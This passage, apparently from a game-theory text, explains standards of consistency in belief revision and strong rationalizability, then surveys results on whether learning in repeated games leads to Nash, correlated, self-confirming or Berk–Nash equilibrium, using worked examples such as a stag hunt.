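| **L** | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **R** | 6 + ε | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Here ε is a small positive number. If Isa is certain that Joe will quit, she starts with R to get the extra ε. If he continues instead, she has to form a new belief about whether he will go left or right. After R, she prefers to go down if she thinks left is less than 50% likely, since 8 × 0.5 = 4. If she had started with L, she would prefer to go down if she thought left was more than 40% likely, since 5 × 0.4 = 2.

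Suppose that if she chose L and Joe surprised her by continuing, she would think left 30% likely, but if she chose R and he surprised her in the same way, she would think it 60% likely. She learns the same thing about him in both cases, that he continued. He chose before he could have seen her move, so her own choice is no evidence about his. Her two reactions are therefore inconsistent, but she would notice this only if she compared them, and she will never experience both.

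### Three standards of consistency

A *belief system* gives a player's beliefs at each of her information sets, as probabilities over those strategies of the others that could lead there. It is a revision rule for the game at hand. Battigalli and colleagues compare three standards that it could meet:

- *Forward consistency.* The chain rule holds along every path, so it connects her beliefs at an information set h with her beliefs at any later one, h′.
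- *Standard consistency.* The chain rule also holds across different branches of the tree. Her beliefs about the others depend only on what she has learned about them, and the same information leads to the same beliefs whatever she herself has done.
- *Complete consistency.* The chain rule holds for every hypothesis about the others, including those that no observation in the game could ever confirm.

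In symbols, forward consistency requires that for every strategy s of the others that is compatible with h′,

P(s given h′) = P(s given h) / P(h′ given h)

whenever P(h′ given h) is positive. Here P(h′ given h) is the probability she assigns at h to all the others' strategies that are compatible with h′.

Isa's reactions of 30% and 60% are forward consistent because she gave zero probability to Joe's continuing, so the formula doesn't apply, and neither information set comes after the other. Standard consistency rules them out because the information about Joe is the same in both cases.

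Another of their examples shows the difference between standard and complete consistency more clearly. Joe can end the game or pick one of the letters a, b and c, and Isa picks a pair of letters. If Joe's letter is in her pair, she learns this, but not which letter he picked. She is initially certain that he will end the game. She might think a more likely than b if she picked the pair ab, b more likely than c if she picked bc, and c more likely than a if she picked ac. Standard consistency allows this cycle because none of the three pairs contains another. Complete consistency rules it out because she must also have a belief for the case in which she knows only that Joe picked some letter, and no single belief can rank the letters in a cycle.

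Complete consistency implies standard consistency, which implies forward consistency. Forward and standard consistency coincide in games of perfect information and can differ only when two players move at the same time, as Isa and Joe do. Complete consistency can be stricter than both even with perfect information. In two-player games, it is equivalent to a one-person version of Kreps and Wilson's consistency, in which a sequence of vanishing mistakes generates all of a player's beliefs.

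The three standards correspond to different degrees of introspection. A player who knows her current beliefs, and knows that she will update them when she can, has *partial introspection*. She doesn't ask what she would believe at information sets she thinks play can't reach, so she has no reason to reconcile those beliefs, and one can expect only forward consistency of her. A player with full introspection does ask about those information sets, and she would notice that she reacts differently to the same information about Joe. If she corrects this, her beliefs meet the standard condition. Complete consistency would come naturally to a player who also asks what she would believe if she knew things the game can never show her.

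This correspondence is an interpretation, and it isn't exact. Battigalli and colleagues point out that a player's beliefs could be completely consistent because of the way she forms them, even if she can't predict any of them. A player may also know her reactions fully and see no reason to change them.

### Planning forward and folding back

The degree of introspection also affects how a player can plan. A player who *folds back* starts with her last moves, predicts what she would believe and do at each one, and uses those predictions to work out her earlier moves. This produces a complete strategy. It requires full introspection because she must know her beliefs at every information set, including those she considers impossible.

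*Forward planning* requires less of the player. At the start, she considers only the information sets that she thinks play may reach, and picks the plan that looks best. If something surprises her, she forms a new belief and plans again. If Isa is certain that Joe will quit, her whole plan is to play R. If he continues, she decides then what to do next.

An observer could still describe what she would do as the reduced strategy "R, then down", although she may never have intended the second part. This description is enough for Joe, who has to predict what she will do but doesn't need to know when she decided on it.

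Under forward consistency, both ways of planning lead to the same behaviour. Andrés Perea proved in 2002 that folding back then always produces a strategy that is best at every information set. Any strategy that a forward planner might carry out is a best reply at each information set it allows her to reach. If she replaces its choices at all other information sets with the ones she would get by folding back, the new strategy is best at every information set. Her observed play stays the same, because the two strategies differ only at information sets that the original strategy prevents her from reaching.

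### The game in three rounds

Strong rationalizability solves the game of Isa and Joe in three rounds. The rounds are the same under all three standards of consistency.

1. Joe gets at least 6 by quitting. If he continues and plans to go left, he gets at most 5, so the procedure removes that strategy. Continuing and then going right can be rational, since it gives him 8 if Isa starts with R and goes down. For Isa, "L, then across" is worse than "R, then across" whatever Joe does, so it goes too. Her other three reduced strategies survive.
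2. Isa now strongly believes that Joe is rational. If she thinks he may continue, she expects him to go right afterwards, so R followed by down is best. If she is certain that he will quit, she still starts with R, for the sake of ε. Should he surprise her by continuing, she can explain this as rational only if he intends to go right, so she goes down. Only "R, then down" survives.
3. Joe expects this. He continues and goes right, and both players get 8.

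Battigalli and colleagues keep "L, then across" in the first round, which is correct only when ε is zero, but this does not affect the later rounds.

In the second round, Isa's choice depends on her initial belief and the belief she would have if Joe continued after R. The second information set follows the first, so forward consistency already imposes everything the chain rule requires of these two beliefs. Standard consistency also requires her to hold the same belief about Joe if he had continued after L, but this never affects what she does because she doesn't start with L.

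### Why the standards lead to the same predictions

The general theorem states that in finite games where players never forget what they have seen or done, the strongly rationalizable strategies are the same under forward, standard and complete consistency. A stricter standard allows fewer belief systems, so it can't justify a strategy that a looser one does not. The rest of the proof shows, in three steps, that any strategy that is a best reply to some forward-consistent beliefs is also a best reply to some completely consistent beliefs.

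1. *Discard the beliefs that don't matter.* Whether the strategy is a best reply depends only on the player's beliefs at information sets that the strategy allows her to reach. Drop all the others.
2. *Look at the beliefs that remain.* The strategy fixes the player's own actions, so only the others' behaviour can determine which of the remaining information sets she reaches. For any two of them, either one follows the other or they reveal incompatible things about the others. In the first case the forward chain rule already connects her beliefs. In the second case there is no overlap in what she has learned, so no version of the chain rule connects them directly.
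3. *Fill in the rest.* Arrange the remaining beliefs in a list, with those based on less information before those based on more. For any hypothesis about the others, find the first belief on the list that gives it positive probability, and condition that belief on the hypothesis. If there is none, use a completely consistent system chosen in advance.

To see that the new beliefs obey the chain rule, take a broad hypothesis and a narrower one contained in it, and suppose that the narrower one has positive probability given the broader one. The belief used for the broad hypothesis then gives positive probability to the narrow one as well. No earlier belief on the list can do so, because it would also have given positive probability to the broad one and would have come first there too. Both new beliefs therefore come from the same old belief by conditional probability, as the chain rule requires.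 (When the broad hypothesis has no match on the list, neither does the narrow one, and both beliefs come from the system chosen in advance.)

Strong rationalizability also requires the player to believe, wherever possible, that the others are using the strategies that have survived the most rounds. Meeting this requirement takes a small change to the third step. When searching the list, one counts only the probability that a belief gives to the strategies that have survived the most rounds among those compatible with the hypothesis. The system chosen in advance must also have the same strong beliefs.

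All three standards therefore leave the same strategies after the first round. Players can then form beliefs about the same strategies in the second round, so the three standards again leave the same strategies, and so on until no more can be removed.

Isa's beliefs illustrate the construction. She thinks left is 30% likely after L and 60% likely after R. These beliefs support the complete strategy "start with R, and go across whatever happened first", because going across requires her to think left at most 40% likely after L and at least 50% likely after R. No standard system supports this strategy. But a player who starts with R never uses her belief after L, so one can change it from 30% to 60%. Isa would then plan to go down after L, but she would still play "R, then across", and her beliefs would be completely consistent.

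The revision rule still matters despite this result. In the first round, when Isa is surprised after R, she goes across if she thinks left is 60% likely and down if she thinks it is 30% likely. By the theorem, a belief she would have had on another branch, after a move she did not make, does not further limit how she can behave.

Battigalli and colleagues extend this result to the weaker form of rationalizability, in which players believe in one another's rationality at the start but may believe anything after a surprise. They also extend it to backwards rationalizability in games where players observe all past moves. For strong rationalizability, one can ignore information sets at which a player watches but has no choice to make. Someone computing these predictions can therefore use the loosest standard, which is usually the easiest to work with.

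### Assumptions the theorem does not cover

The theorem compares standards of consistency while holding fixed how players explain a surprise. In the concert game, the prediction depended on whether B took A's entry as deliberate or as a slip. B has only one information set after her entry, so the three standards are the same for him, and each allows him to expect either Chopin or Mozart. We could assume he is more introspective and still not know which explanation he prefers. The theorem also gives no basis for choosing between the two equilibria of the beer and quiche game, because every standard lets the receiver believe anything about the sender after a breakfast he was sure he would not see.

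It can also fail when the analyst knows something specific about the players, such as a local convention, and adds it to the model. The added assumption does not cause this failure if it concerns only initial beliefs, as in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's derivation of the intuitive criterion. An assumption about what a player would believe after a surprise can cause it, because a stricter standard may carry that assumption over to another branch.

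An example with ε equal to zero shows how. Suppose the players take for granted that Joe is initially certain Isa will play L and then go across, and that Isa would be certain Joe will go right if he continued after L. Joe then quits, since he expects 6 from quitting and 2 from continuing. Isa expects him to quit and is indifferent between L and R. If she starts with R and he continues, forward consistency allows her to expect left and go across. Standard consistency requires her to be as certain of right as she would have been after L, so she goes down. The strategy "R, then across" is therefore possible under forward consistency but not under standard consistency. The predicted outcome is the same in both cases because Joe quits. The predictions differ only about what Isa would do if he continued.

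An analyst may suspect that the players share such background assumptions without knowing what they are. She could then ask which strategies are compatible with rationality and common strong belief in rationality under some set of assumptions. The answer also depends on the standard, and here Isa's lack of introspection affects what Joe can believe. Battigalli and colleagues add a move for each player. Isa gets a third opening, M, which is never rational, and Joe gets a third final move, m, which pays him only if Isa opened with M. At his last move, Joe can't tell whether she opened with M or with one of the other two moves and then went down.

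The strategies that the analyst attributes to Isa must include every best reply to the beliefs that justify them. Under forward consistency, one belief system can justify both "L, then across" and "R, then across" and no other strategy. If Joe expects only these two, he doesn't expect to reach his last move. If he does reach it, neither strategy explains why, so he may believe that she opened with M, and choose m. Under standard consistency, any beliefs that justify going across after L also justify going down after R, because in both cases she must think left unlikely. "R, then down" must therefore be included too. Under strong belief, Joe accepts this strategy as the explanation for reaching his last move, and m is no longer a reasonable choice.

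### A change of mind without a surprise

Even forward consistency requires that a player not change her beliefs without a reason. In a simpler game, again with the same payoff for both players, Isa makes the first two moves:

| How the game ends | Both players receive |
|---|---|
| Isa stops at once | 2 |
| Isa continues, then stops | 1 |
| Isa continues twice, Joe goes left | 4 |
| Isa continues twice, Joe goes right | 0 |

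Joe does nothing between Isa's two moves, so she learns nothing about him, and the chain rule requires her to have the same belief about him both times. Suppose instead that she thinks left 75% likely at the start but will think it only 20% likely after she continues. At the start, continuing twice is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 to her, more than 2. At her second move, continuing is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the 1 she would get by stopping, so no strategy is best at both moves.

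If Isa doesn't foresee her change of mind, she plans to continue twice. She makes the first move, changes her mind, stops, and gets 1. If she foresees it, she can fold back. She predicts that she would stop at the second move, so continuing now would bring her only 1, and she stops at once for 2. She expects that she would stop later, much as she might expect a mistake from another player, but at the start she doesn't think that stopping then would be right.

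The two Isas have the same payoffs and the same beliefs at each point, and nothing unexpected happens to either of them. They still make different first moves because only one of them knows how her beliefs will change. To predict the play of someone who violates the chain rule in this way, an observer has to know both how the player's beliefs will change and whether the player expects the change. Researchers have found that language models can violate the rule in this way.

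## What learning from repeated play requires of the updating rule

When players meet the same game many times, some predictions require very few assumptions about their beliefs, but others still depend on how they revise them. A player who is wrong about her opponent will see him do things she thought unlikely, and almost any sensible revision should then bring her closer to the truth. Economists often defend Nash equilibrium on these grounds, arguing that players will learn it and so don't have to reason their way to it. But experience does not lead players to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and where it does, the equilibrium they reach can depend on how strongly they react to a single observation.

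In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game, called the *stage game*, in every round, and everyone sees what the others did. A strategy for the repeated game specifies an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of earlier rounds. Players usually give later payoffs less weight than earlier ones, and a very impatient player cares almost only about the current round.

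### A grain of truth

The best-known positive result is in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players know their own payoffs but not one another's strategies. Each starts with a belief about the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises her expected payoff. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, the players learn to predict future play, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

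The simplest way to be compatible is to have a *grain of truth*, which means giving positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies. The theorem requires only a weaker condition, *absolute continuity*, under which each player's beliefs give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the actual strategies. Players who meet this condition never need belief revision during play, because they can use conditional probability to update on everything they will observe.

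Even a tiny grain is enough. Suppose A is using a strategy that involves no randomization, and B gives that strategy probability 1/100. He then gives probability at least 1/100 to the exact sequence of moves she will make. That probability is the product of the probabilities he gives to her actual move in each round. Whenever he gives her actual move a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, and seven such rounds would bring it to 1/128 or less. So he can be this wrong at most six times, however long they play. With a grain of one in a million, he could be this wrong at most 19 times.

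In a game with finitely many rounds, absolute continuity is a mild condition. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that it only ensures that the players can use Bayes' rule. It is stronger in an infinite game, where it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time. Suppose B thinks A chooses each move by tossing the same coin, and he considers every bias equally likely. He then assigns probability zero to the long-run share of Heads being exactly half. If her coin is fair, his beliefs violate the condition, but he still learns to predict her. The condition is sufficient for learning, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

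### Why both players rarely have one

An analyst who knows one player's strategy can easily give the other player beliefs that contain a grain of truth. Explaining why both players' beliefs should contain one is much harder, because each player's strategy is a best reply to her own beliefs, and her opponent may never have considered it.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, illustrates this with matching pennies. A and B each show Heads or Tails. A wins 1 from B if the pennies match, and B wins 1 from A if they don't. Each player gives positive probability to exactly three strategies for the other: toss a fair coin every round, always play Heads, or always play Tails. If B shows Heads in the first round, A can rule out "always Tails", so she thinks Heads is more likely than Tails and plays Heads. One best reply for her is to play either side first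 and then stick with whatever B showed in the first round. B has a similar best reply, except that he sticks with the opposite of what A showed. Neither strategy is among the three that the other player thought possible.

Suppose both show Heads in the first round. A wins and stays with Heads, while B switches to Tails. In the second round A sees Tails, which rules out both "always Heads" and "always Tails", so she becomes certain that B is tossing a coin. All moves are equally good against a fair coin, so she may as well keep playing Heads. B keeps playing Tails, so A loses every round from then on. She keeps believing that his next move is a coin toss because she has no other hypothesis left.

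The published version, Nachbar (1997), shows that lengthening her very short list of hypotheses does not help as long as the list is *neutral*. Roughly, a neutral list does not depend on the payoffs, treats both players and all actions alike, and includes trivial variants of every strategy on it, such as the same strategy with Heads and Tails exchanged. If both players optimise with such beliefs, then in many repeated games each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

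In matching pennies, for any strategy of A's that does not randomize, B has a strategy that beats it in every round. If A's strategy is a best reply to her beliefs, she must be convinced that B is not using that winning strategy. Otherwise she would come to recognise it and change her play, since she can break even on average by tossing a coin. But if A's strategy is simple enough to be on the list, so is the one that beats it, because B only has to work out her move and do the opposite. A therefore can't both learn to predict every strategy on the list and find her own best reply there. Randomizing doesn't help, since a randomized strategy is a best reply only if the unrandomized strategies it mixes are best replies too.

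Complexity is another way to see the same difficulty. Suppose each player expects the other to use a strategy that fits in a thousand-line computer program. A best reply has to exploit whatever a player might learn about all such programs, so it will not fit in a thousand lines. If both players also consider longer programs, their best replies become longer still. Considering every possible strategy doesn't work either, because no beliefs allow player A to learn them all. Whatever method A uses to predict B, some strategy of B's always does whatever is less likely under that method.

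Nachbar proves this for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes (the choice of concerts in the earlier example), however patient the players are. He also proves it for sufficiently impatient players in other games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. He does not claim that learning must fail, since players could happen to have suitable beliefs. But they would then be partly coordinated before the first round, and learning was supposed to explain how they become coordinated.

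Nachbar later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman replied in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that the result requires more than convergence needs, because players only have to be able to learn the optimal strategies on the list, not every strategy. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. The difficulty is therefore most serious when one player gains from being unpredictable.

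### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that no way of learning, Bayesian or not, succeeds in matching pennies when rational players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. The result holds whatever the players believe.

In their example, the players compete for small prizes instead of money. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show Heads and a milk shake if both show Tails. A buys B a coke if A shows Heads and B shows Tails, and a bag of chips if A shows Tails and B shows Heads. Neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. We assume for now that they care only about the current round.

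If B strictly prefers one side, given his prediction, he is certain to play it. If A predicts well, she foresees this and is certain to play her best reply to it. But there is no pair of certain moves in this game that are best replies to each other. So both can predict well only if at least one of them randomizes, and a rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent. Suppose that the history of play leads B to expect Heads from A with probability 0.127. To be indifferent, he would need

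0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake)

where u is his utility. His tastes were fixed before the game and could have had any value in some range, so this equation would hold only by an extraordinary coincidence. A finite number of rounds can produce only finitely many histories, and so only finitely many predictions for B to make. The probability that his tastes fit any of the resulting equations is zero. In almost every round, then, at least one player is predicting badly.

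Patient players are harder to analyze because they may randomize now for the sake of later rounds. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to predict, neither could expect to gain much from the other, so both would have to randomize for many rounds in a row. That again requires a coincidence in their payoffs. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, with a small random change to each payoff before play begins. For almost all such changes, it is certain that some player never learns to predict and that play does not come close to Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. These two players therefore cannot both satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, since they would then learn to predict each other.

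In *fictitious play*, a learning rule from 1951, each player uses the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as the forecast for the next round and plays a best reply to it. In matching pennies the frequencies approach one half, as in the Nash equilibrium, so an outside observer may notice nothing wrong. Each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, but typically neither ever randomizes. Each has a wrong model of how the other learns, because each assumes the other's behaviour is fixed when the other is also responding to past moves. In some larger games, first described by Lloyd Shapley, even the frequencies keep cycling, and the players never detect the pattern.

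### Low regret and correlated equilibrium

A different approach does not ask players to predict anything. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule they call *regret matching*. Suppose a player chose action j in the last round. For every other action k, she looks at all the past rounds in which she chose j and asks how much more she would have earned by choosing k in each of them, if the others had done exactly what they did. Divided by the number of rounds played so far, and counted as zero if negative, this is her regret R(j, k). In the next round she switches from j to k with probability

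R(j, k) / μ

where μ is a constant large enough to leave her some chance of repeating j. She needs to know her own payoffs and what everyone did in the past, but not the others' payoffs.

If all players follow this rule, the record of their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The private signals in such an equilibrium are like instructions from a referee, who draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only her own part. Nobody gains by disobeying. If the referee draws from the record of past rounds, a player who is told to play j but plays k instead gains on average exactly what she regrets not having gained by playing k for j in the past. So if nobody has any regret, nobody gains by disobeying. This holds however the players came to have low regret, so an observer who knows that everyone's regrets vanish can predict correlated equilibrium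 without knowing their revision rules.

The players can know even less. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell modify the rule for players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received. These players may not know how many opponents they have.

Many learning algorithms meet a weaker standard, under which a player compares her total payoff only with what she would have earned by playing one fixed action in every round. If each player's regret in this sense vanishes, average play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by committing to a single action before hearing the imaginary referee's recommendation, though she might gain by disobeying some recommendations after hearing them.

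These predictions require little of the updating rule, but they rule out few outcomes. In the earlier choice of concerts, if A and B both go to Chopin on odd days and to Mozart on even days, neither has any regret, and the record is a correlated equilibrium. The same is true if they go to Chopin every day, or to Mozart every day. Regret is also calculated with the other players' actions held fixed, so a player with no regret may still have missed a better outcome that she could have reached if the others had reacted to a change in her behaviour.

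### Why the same methods do not reach Nash equilibrium

The set of correlated equilibria contains every Nash equilibrium, but no rule in a broad class always reaches the smaller set. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove this in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* for uncoupled rules under which the players' mixed strategies change smoothly over time. A rule is *uncoupled* if the change in a player's strategy depends on her own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the others' payoffs. The result holds even for games that have only one Nash equilibrium, and it does not require the players to be rational.

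One of the two proofs uses a game with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each of them plays both actions with probability 1/2. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the new equilibrium has player 1 playing her first action with a slightly different probability, say 0.51, to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 1/2. A rule that finds equilibria must leave player 1 at 0.51 in the new game. But her own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave her at 0.51 in the original game when the others are at 1/2, instead of moving her back towards 1/2. The same is true of players 2 and 3. Without any such correction, the equilibrium cannot be stable, and some small departures from it grow instead of dying out.

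Aumann and Brandenburger's first result is that players who know their own payoffs and one another's actions are in Nash equilibrium if they are rational. An uncoupled rule uses only this information, and Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that converging to equilibrium is a stricter requirement than being in it. They suggest, half seriously, that coordination is conserved, so if the equilibrium concept involves none, the learning rule has to supply it. Some uncoupled rules converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player's payoffs reveal the other's. Others stay near a Nash equilibrium most of the time in any game, but repeatedly leave it.

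A later theorem by Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, 2022; published 2023) also covers rules that use everyone's payoffs. They treat a learning rule as a dynamical system, in which the players' current mixed strategies determine the next ones. In some games, no such system has long-run behaviour that coincides with the set of Nash equilibria, or even with the set of approximate ones. Because the theorem concerns the whole set, it still allows a rule that converges to one particular equilibrium from every starting point. Such a rule is easy to write down, but someone has to compute that equilibrium first and choose it over the others, so the players have not found it by learning.

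Computation may be a further obstacle. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast method can solve every problem in the class. According to a still unproved conjecture in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), such a method would exist if every game had a learning rule that converges to Nash equilibrium and is easy to compute at each step.

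### Wrong beliefs that experience does not correct

Even players who predict each other perfectly may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. In Halpern's game, both players get 2 if A stops at once, 1 if B stops and 3 if nobody stops. Suppose A believes B would stop, but he would continue. So she stops at once, and B never moves. Even if they play this way a thousand times, A sees what she expects each time and never discovers her mistake.

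In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced *self-confirming equilibrium* for such cases. Each player makes a best reply to her beliefs, and her beliefs agree with everything she observes in play, but they may be wrong about what would happen off the path of play. Learning by observation can't be expected to lead to anything stricter, because it provides no evidence about actions nobody takes.

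With two players, this often makes no difference to the predicted course of play. A also stops in a Nash equilibrium in which B actually plans to stop. Kalai and Lehrer use the same idea to derive Nash equilibrium from accurate prediction. Nachbar explains that they replace the players' plans at unreached points with what the others believe those plans to be, which leaves the path of play almost unchanged.

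In a game with three players, two of them can hold beliefs about the third that can't both be right. Suppose A and B each get 1 if both keep quiet. If either speaks up, C, who can't tell which of them spoke, gives a prize of 3 to A or to B. A keeps quiet because she thinks C would give the prize to B, and B keeps quiet because he thinks C would give it to A. C never has to choose, so neither belief is tested. In a Nash equilibrium both beliefs would have to be correct, which is impossible because A keeps quiet only if the chance that C would choose A is at most 1/3, and B keeps quiet only if that same chance is at least 2/3. Silence is therefore a self-confirming outcome but not a Nash one. It requires A and B to disagree about a choice C never makes, and the refinements of Nash equilibrium rule out such disagreement by assumption.

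A player could test her beliefs by experimenting. If A continued once in Halpern's game, she would risk little and might learn that B continues too. But B would be responding to a player who had stopped a thousand times in a row before continuing. Whether he took this as a slip or an invitation would depend on his revision rule, and A would learn only how he responds when she continues after a thousand stops.

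### One mistake in a stag hunt

Coordination games are a favourable case for learning because neither player gains by being unpredictable. In a *stag hunt*, two players each choose between hunting stag, which requires both of them, and hunting hare, which either can do alone. Stag yields a payoff of 4 if the other player also chooses stag and 0 if not, while hare always yields 2.9. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are Nash equilibria. A player who cares only about the current round prefers stag if she thinks the other will choose it with probability above 2.9/4 = 0.725.

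Each player starts with two weights, one for stag and one for hare, and adds 1 to the matching weight after seeing what the other player chooses. The probability she assigns to the other choosing stag is the stag weight divided by the total. As Nachbar notes, this counting rule is equivalent to Bayesian updating by someone who thinks the other player chooses stag with the same unknown probability every round. The players never see anything to which they assigned probability zero, and their beliefs always obey the chain rule.

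A light-weight player starts with weights (4, 1), as if she had seen five rounds, and a heavy-weight player starts with (40, 10), as if she had seen fifty. Both begin with a belief of 0.8 in stag, so both intend to hunt stag, and if they did they would become more confident. Suppose instead that both play hare by mistake in round 1.

- *Two light-weight players.* Each now has weights (4, 2), and a belief of 0.667. Both choose hare in round 2, which lowers their beliefs further, and they never return to stag.
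- *Two heavy-weight players.* Each has weights (40, 11), and a belief of 0.784. Both choose stag in round 2 and stay with it.

In a mixed pair, A is the heavy-weight player and B is the light-weight one. The table also includes results for a hare payoff of 3.05, which raises the belief needed to play stag to 0.7625.

| Round | A's belief in stag | B's belief in stag | If hare pays 2.9 | If hare pays 3.05 |
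|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40/51 = 0.784 | 4/6 = 0.667 | A stag, B hare | A stag, B hare |
| 3 | 40/52 = 0.769 | 5/7 = 0.714 | A stag, B hare | A stag, B hare |
| 4 | 40/53 = 0.755 | 6/8 = 0.750 | both stag | both hare |

With a hare payoff of 2.9, A's confidence lasts just long enough for B to regain his, and they stay with stag from round 4 on. With a payoff of 3.05, neither is confident enough by round 4, and they stay with hare. The two light-weight players still end at hare, and the two heavy-weight players at stag, for any hare payoff between about 2.67 and 3.13. Within that range, the mixed pair returns to stag if the payoff is below 3 and ends at hare if it is above 3.

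All the pairs learn to predict each other and end in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so experience does lead to equilibrium here. But the game and the players' first forecasts do not determine which equilibrium they reach. Before round 1, every player thinks the other will choose stag with probability 0.8. To predict the equilibrium, one would also need to know how the players revise that forecast. After seeing a single hare, a light-weight player would lower it to 0.67 and a heavy-weight player to 0.78. Low regret does not identify the equilibrium either, because a player has no long-run regret at either one.

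In the version where hare yields 3.05, A stops choosing stag one round too early. If she also chose stag in round 4, B's belief would rise to 7/9, or 0.778, and he would choose stag in round 5. She would forgo 3.05 once and gain 0.95 in every later round in which they both hunted stag. Her count gives her no reason to do this, because she uses it to predict B's choices as if they came from a fixed tendency, when he is responding to hers.

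## Players who model how others learn, 2016 to 2026

In the stag hunt, A missed her chance to bring B back to stag because she had no model of how he learns. But even a small error in such a model can lead players away from an outcome that simpler learners would reach. In other games, a similar error helps players cooperate.

### The least wrong belief

We can start with a single learner whose model excludes the truth. Someone watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only four chances of heads possible: 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Bayes' rule eventually makes her almost certain of 60%. The statistician Berk showed in 1966 that beliefs in such cases concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, which is the average, over what actually happens, of

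log (true probability of the observation / its probability under the hypothesis)

For the coin, this is 0.02 at 60%, the best fit, and 0.09 at 30%, the next best. If she considers only 25% and 75% possible, the two fit equally well. She then alternates forever between being nearly certain of 25% and nearly certain of 75%, even though she never observes anything she had given zero probability.

In a game, the players' actions affect what they observe, so they also affect which belief fits best. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced *Berk–Nash equilibrium* for this situation in 2016. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, define it for a set of strategies, one per player, where each player has a belief that meets two conditions:

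- *Optimality.* Her strategy is a best reply, given her belief and the others' strategies.
- *Best fit.* Her belief gives positive probability only to those hypotheses in her model that have the smallest divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions the players actually take.

One of their examples, from work by Ba and Gindin, has two overconfident partners who choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Each partner receives on average

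(ability + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂) × θ

minus the cost of her own effort, where θ is an unknown rate of return. Suppose that ability and θ are both 1 and that effort a costs a². Partners who knew their ability would each choose an effort of 1. If both are certain that their ability is 2, they receive less than they expected and blame θ. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each believes that θ is about 0.70 and chooses an effort of about 0.54. This belief predicts average receipts of 2.38, which is exactly what they get, so their experience does not contradict it.

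In self-confirming equilibrium, players can be wrong only about what they never observe. Here the partners' model leaves out the true ability, so no amount of experimenting would lead them to the truth unless they gave up the model.

Berk–Nash equilibrium also assumes that each player is right about how the others play. Esponda and Pouzo justify this by supposing that players count one another's past actions, as in fictitious play. A player who knew how the others learn could try to manipulate them, and play might then settle somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. But a theory of such players would have to specify what each one believes about the others' models of her, what she believes they believe about her model of them, and so on without end. Berk–Nash equilibrium avoids this regress by leaving out players' models of how others learn.

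### Misjudging what others infer

In *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, Murooka and Yamamoto (2025) study players who know that the others are learning too, but overestimate how much the others share their own views. Psychologists call this the false-consensus effect. In some games, even an arbitrarily small error of this kind means there is zero probability that the players' beliefs will settle near the truth.

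In their main example, A and B work on a joint project, and each decides how much to shirk, from 0 to 1. If they shirk x₁ and x₂, the output is

c − θ(x₁ + x₂) + noise

where c is the team's capability and θ is the harm that shirking does. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The players know that θ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and its true value is 0.8. A player who shirks x receives the output plus a private benefit of x − x²/2, so it is best to shirk 1 minus the expected value of θ. They both see the output in every round, but neither sees how much the other shirked. Each takes for granted that the other has the same view of c, and therefore draws the same conclusions about θ.

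This assumption is correct if A and B have the same view of c. They start with the same belief about θ and see the same outputs, so they always agree. If they are also right about c, they learn that θ is 0.8. Suppose instead that B slightly overestimates c. The same output disappoints him more than it does A, so he concludes that shirking is more harmful than she thinks.

Once A and B disagree about θ, new evidence can drive them further apart. Suppose the true θ is 0.8, but A believes it is 0.79 and B believes it is 0.81. A shirks 0.21 and B shirks 0.19, so average output is c − 0.8 × 0.40 = c − 0.32. A thinks B also shirked 0.21, for a total of 0.42, so a loss of 0.32 would imply a θ of 0.76. B thinks the total was 0.38, which would imply a θ of 0.84 (ignoring B's small error about c). Their beliefs differ by 0.02, but the values they infer from the output differ by 0.08.

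Ordinary learning has the larger effect at first and moves both players' beliefs about θ towards 0.8. As their beliefs approach 0.8, that effect weakens and the disagreement has the larger effect. Murooka and Yamamoto prove that if the players' views of c are close to the truth but differ even slightly, then with probability 1 one player becomes certain that θ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9. One then shirks 0.3 and the other 0.1, whereas two well-informed players would each shirk 0.2.

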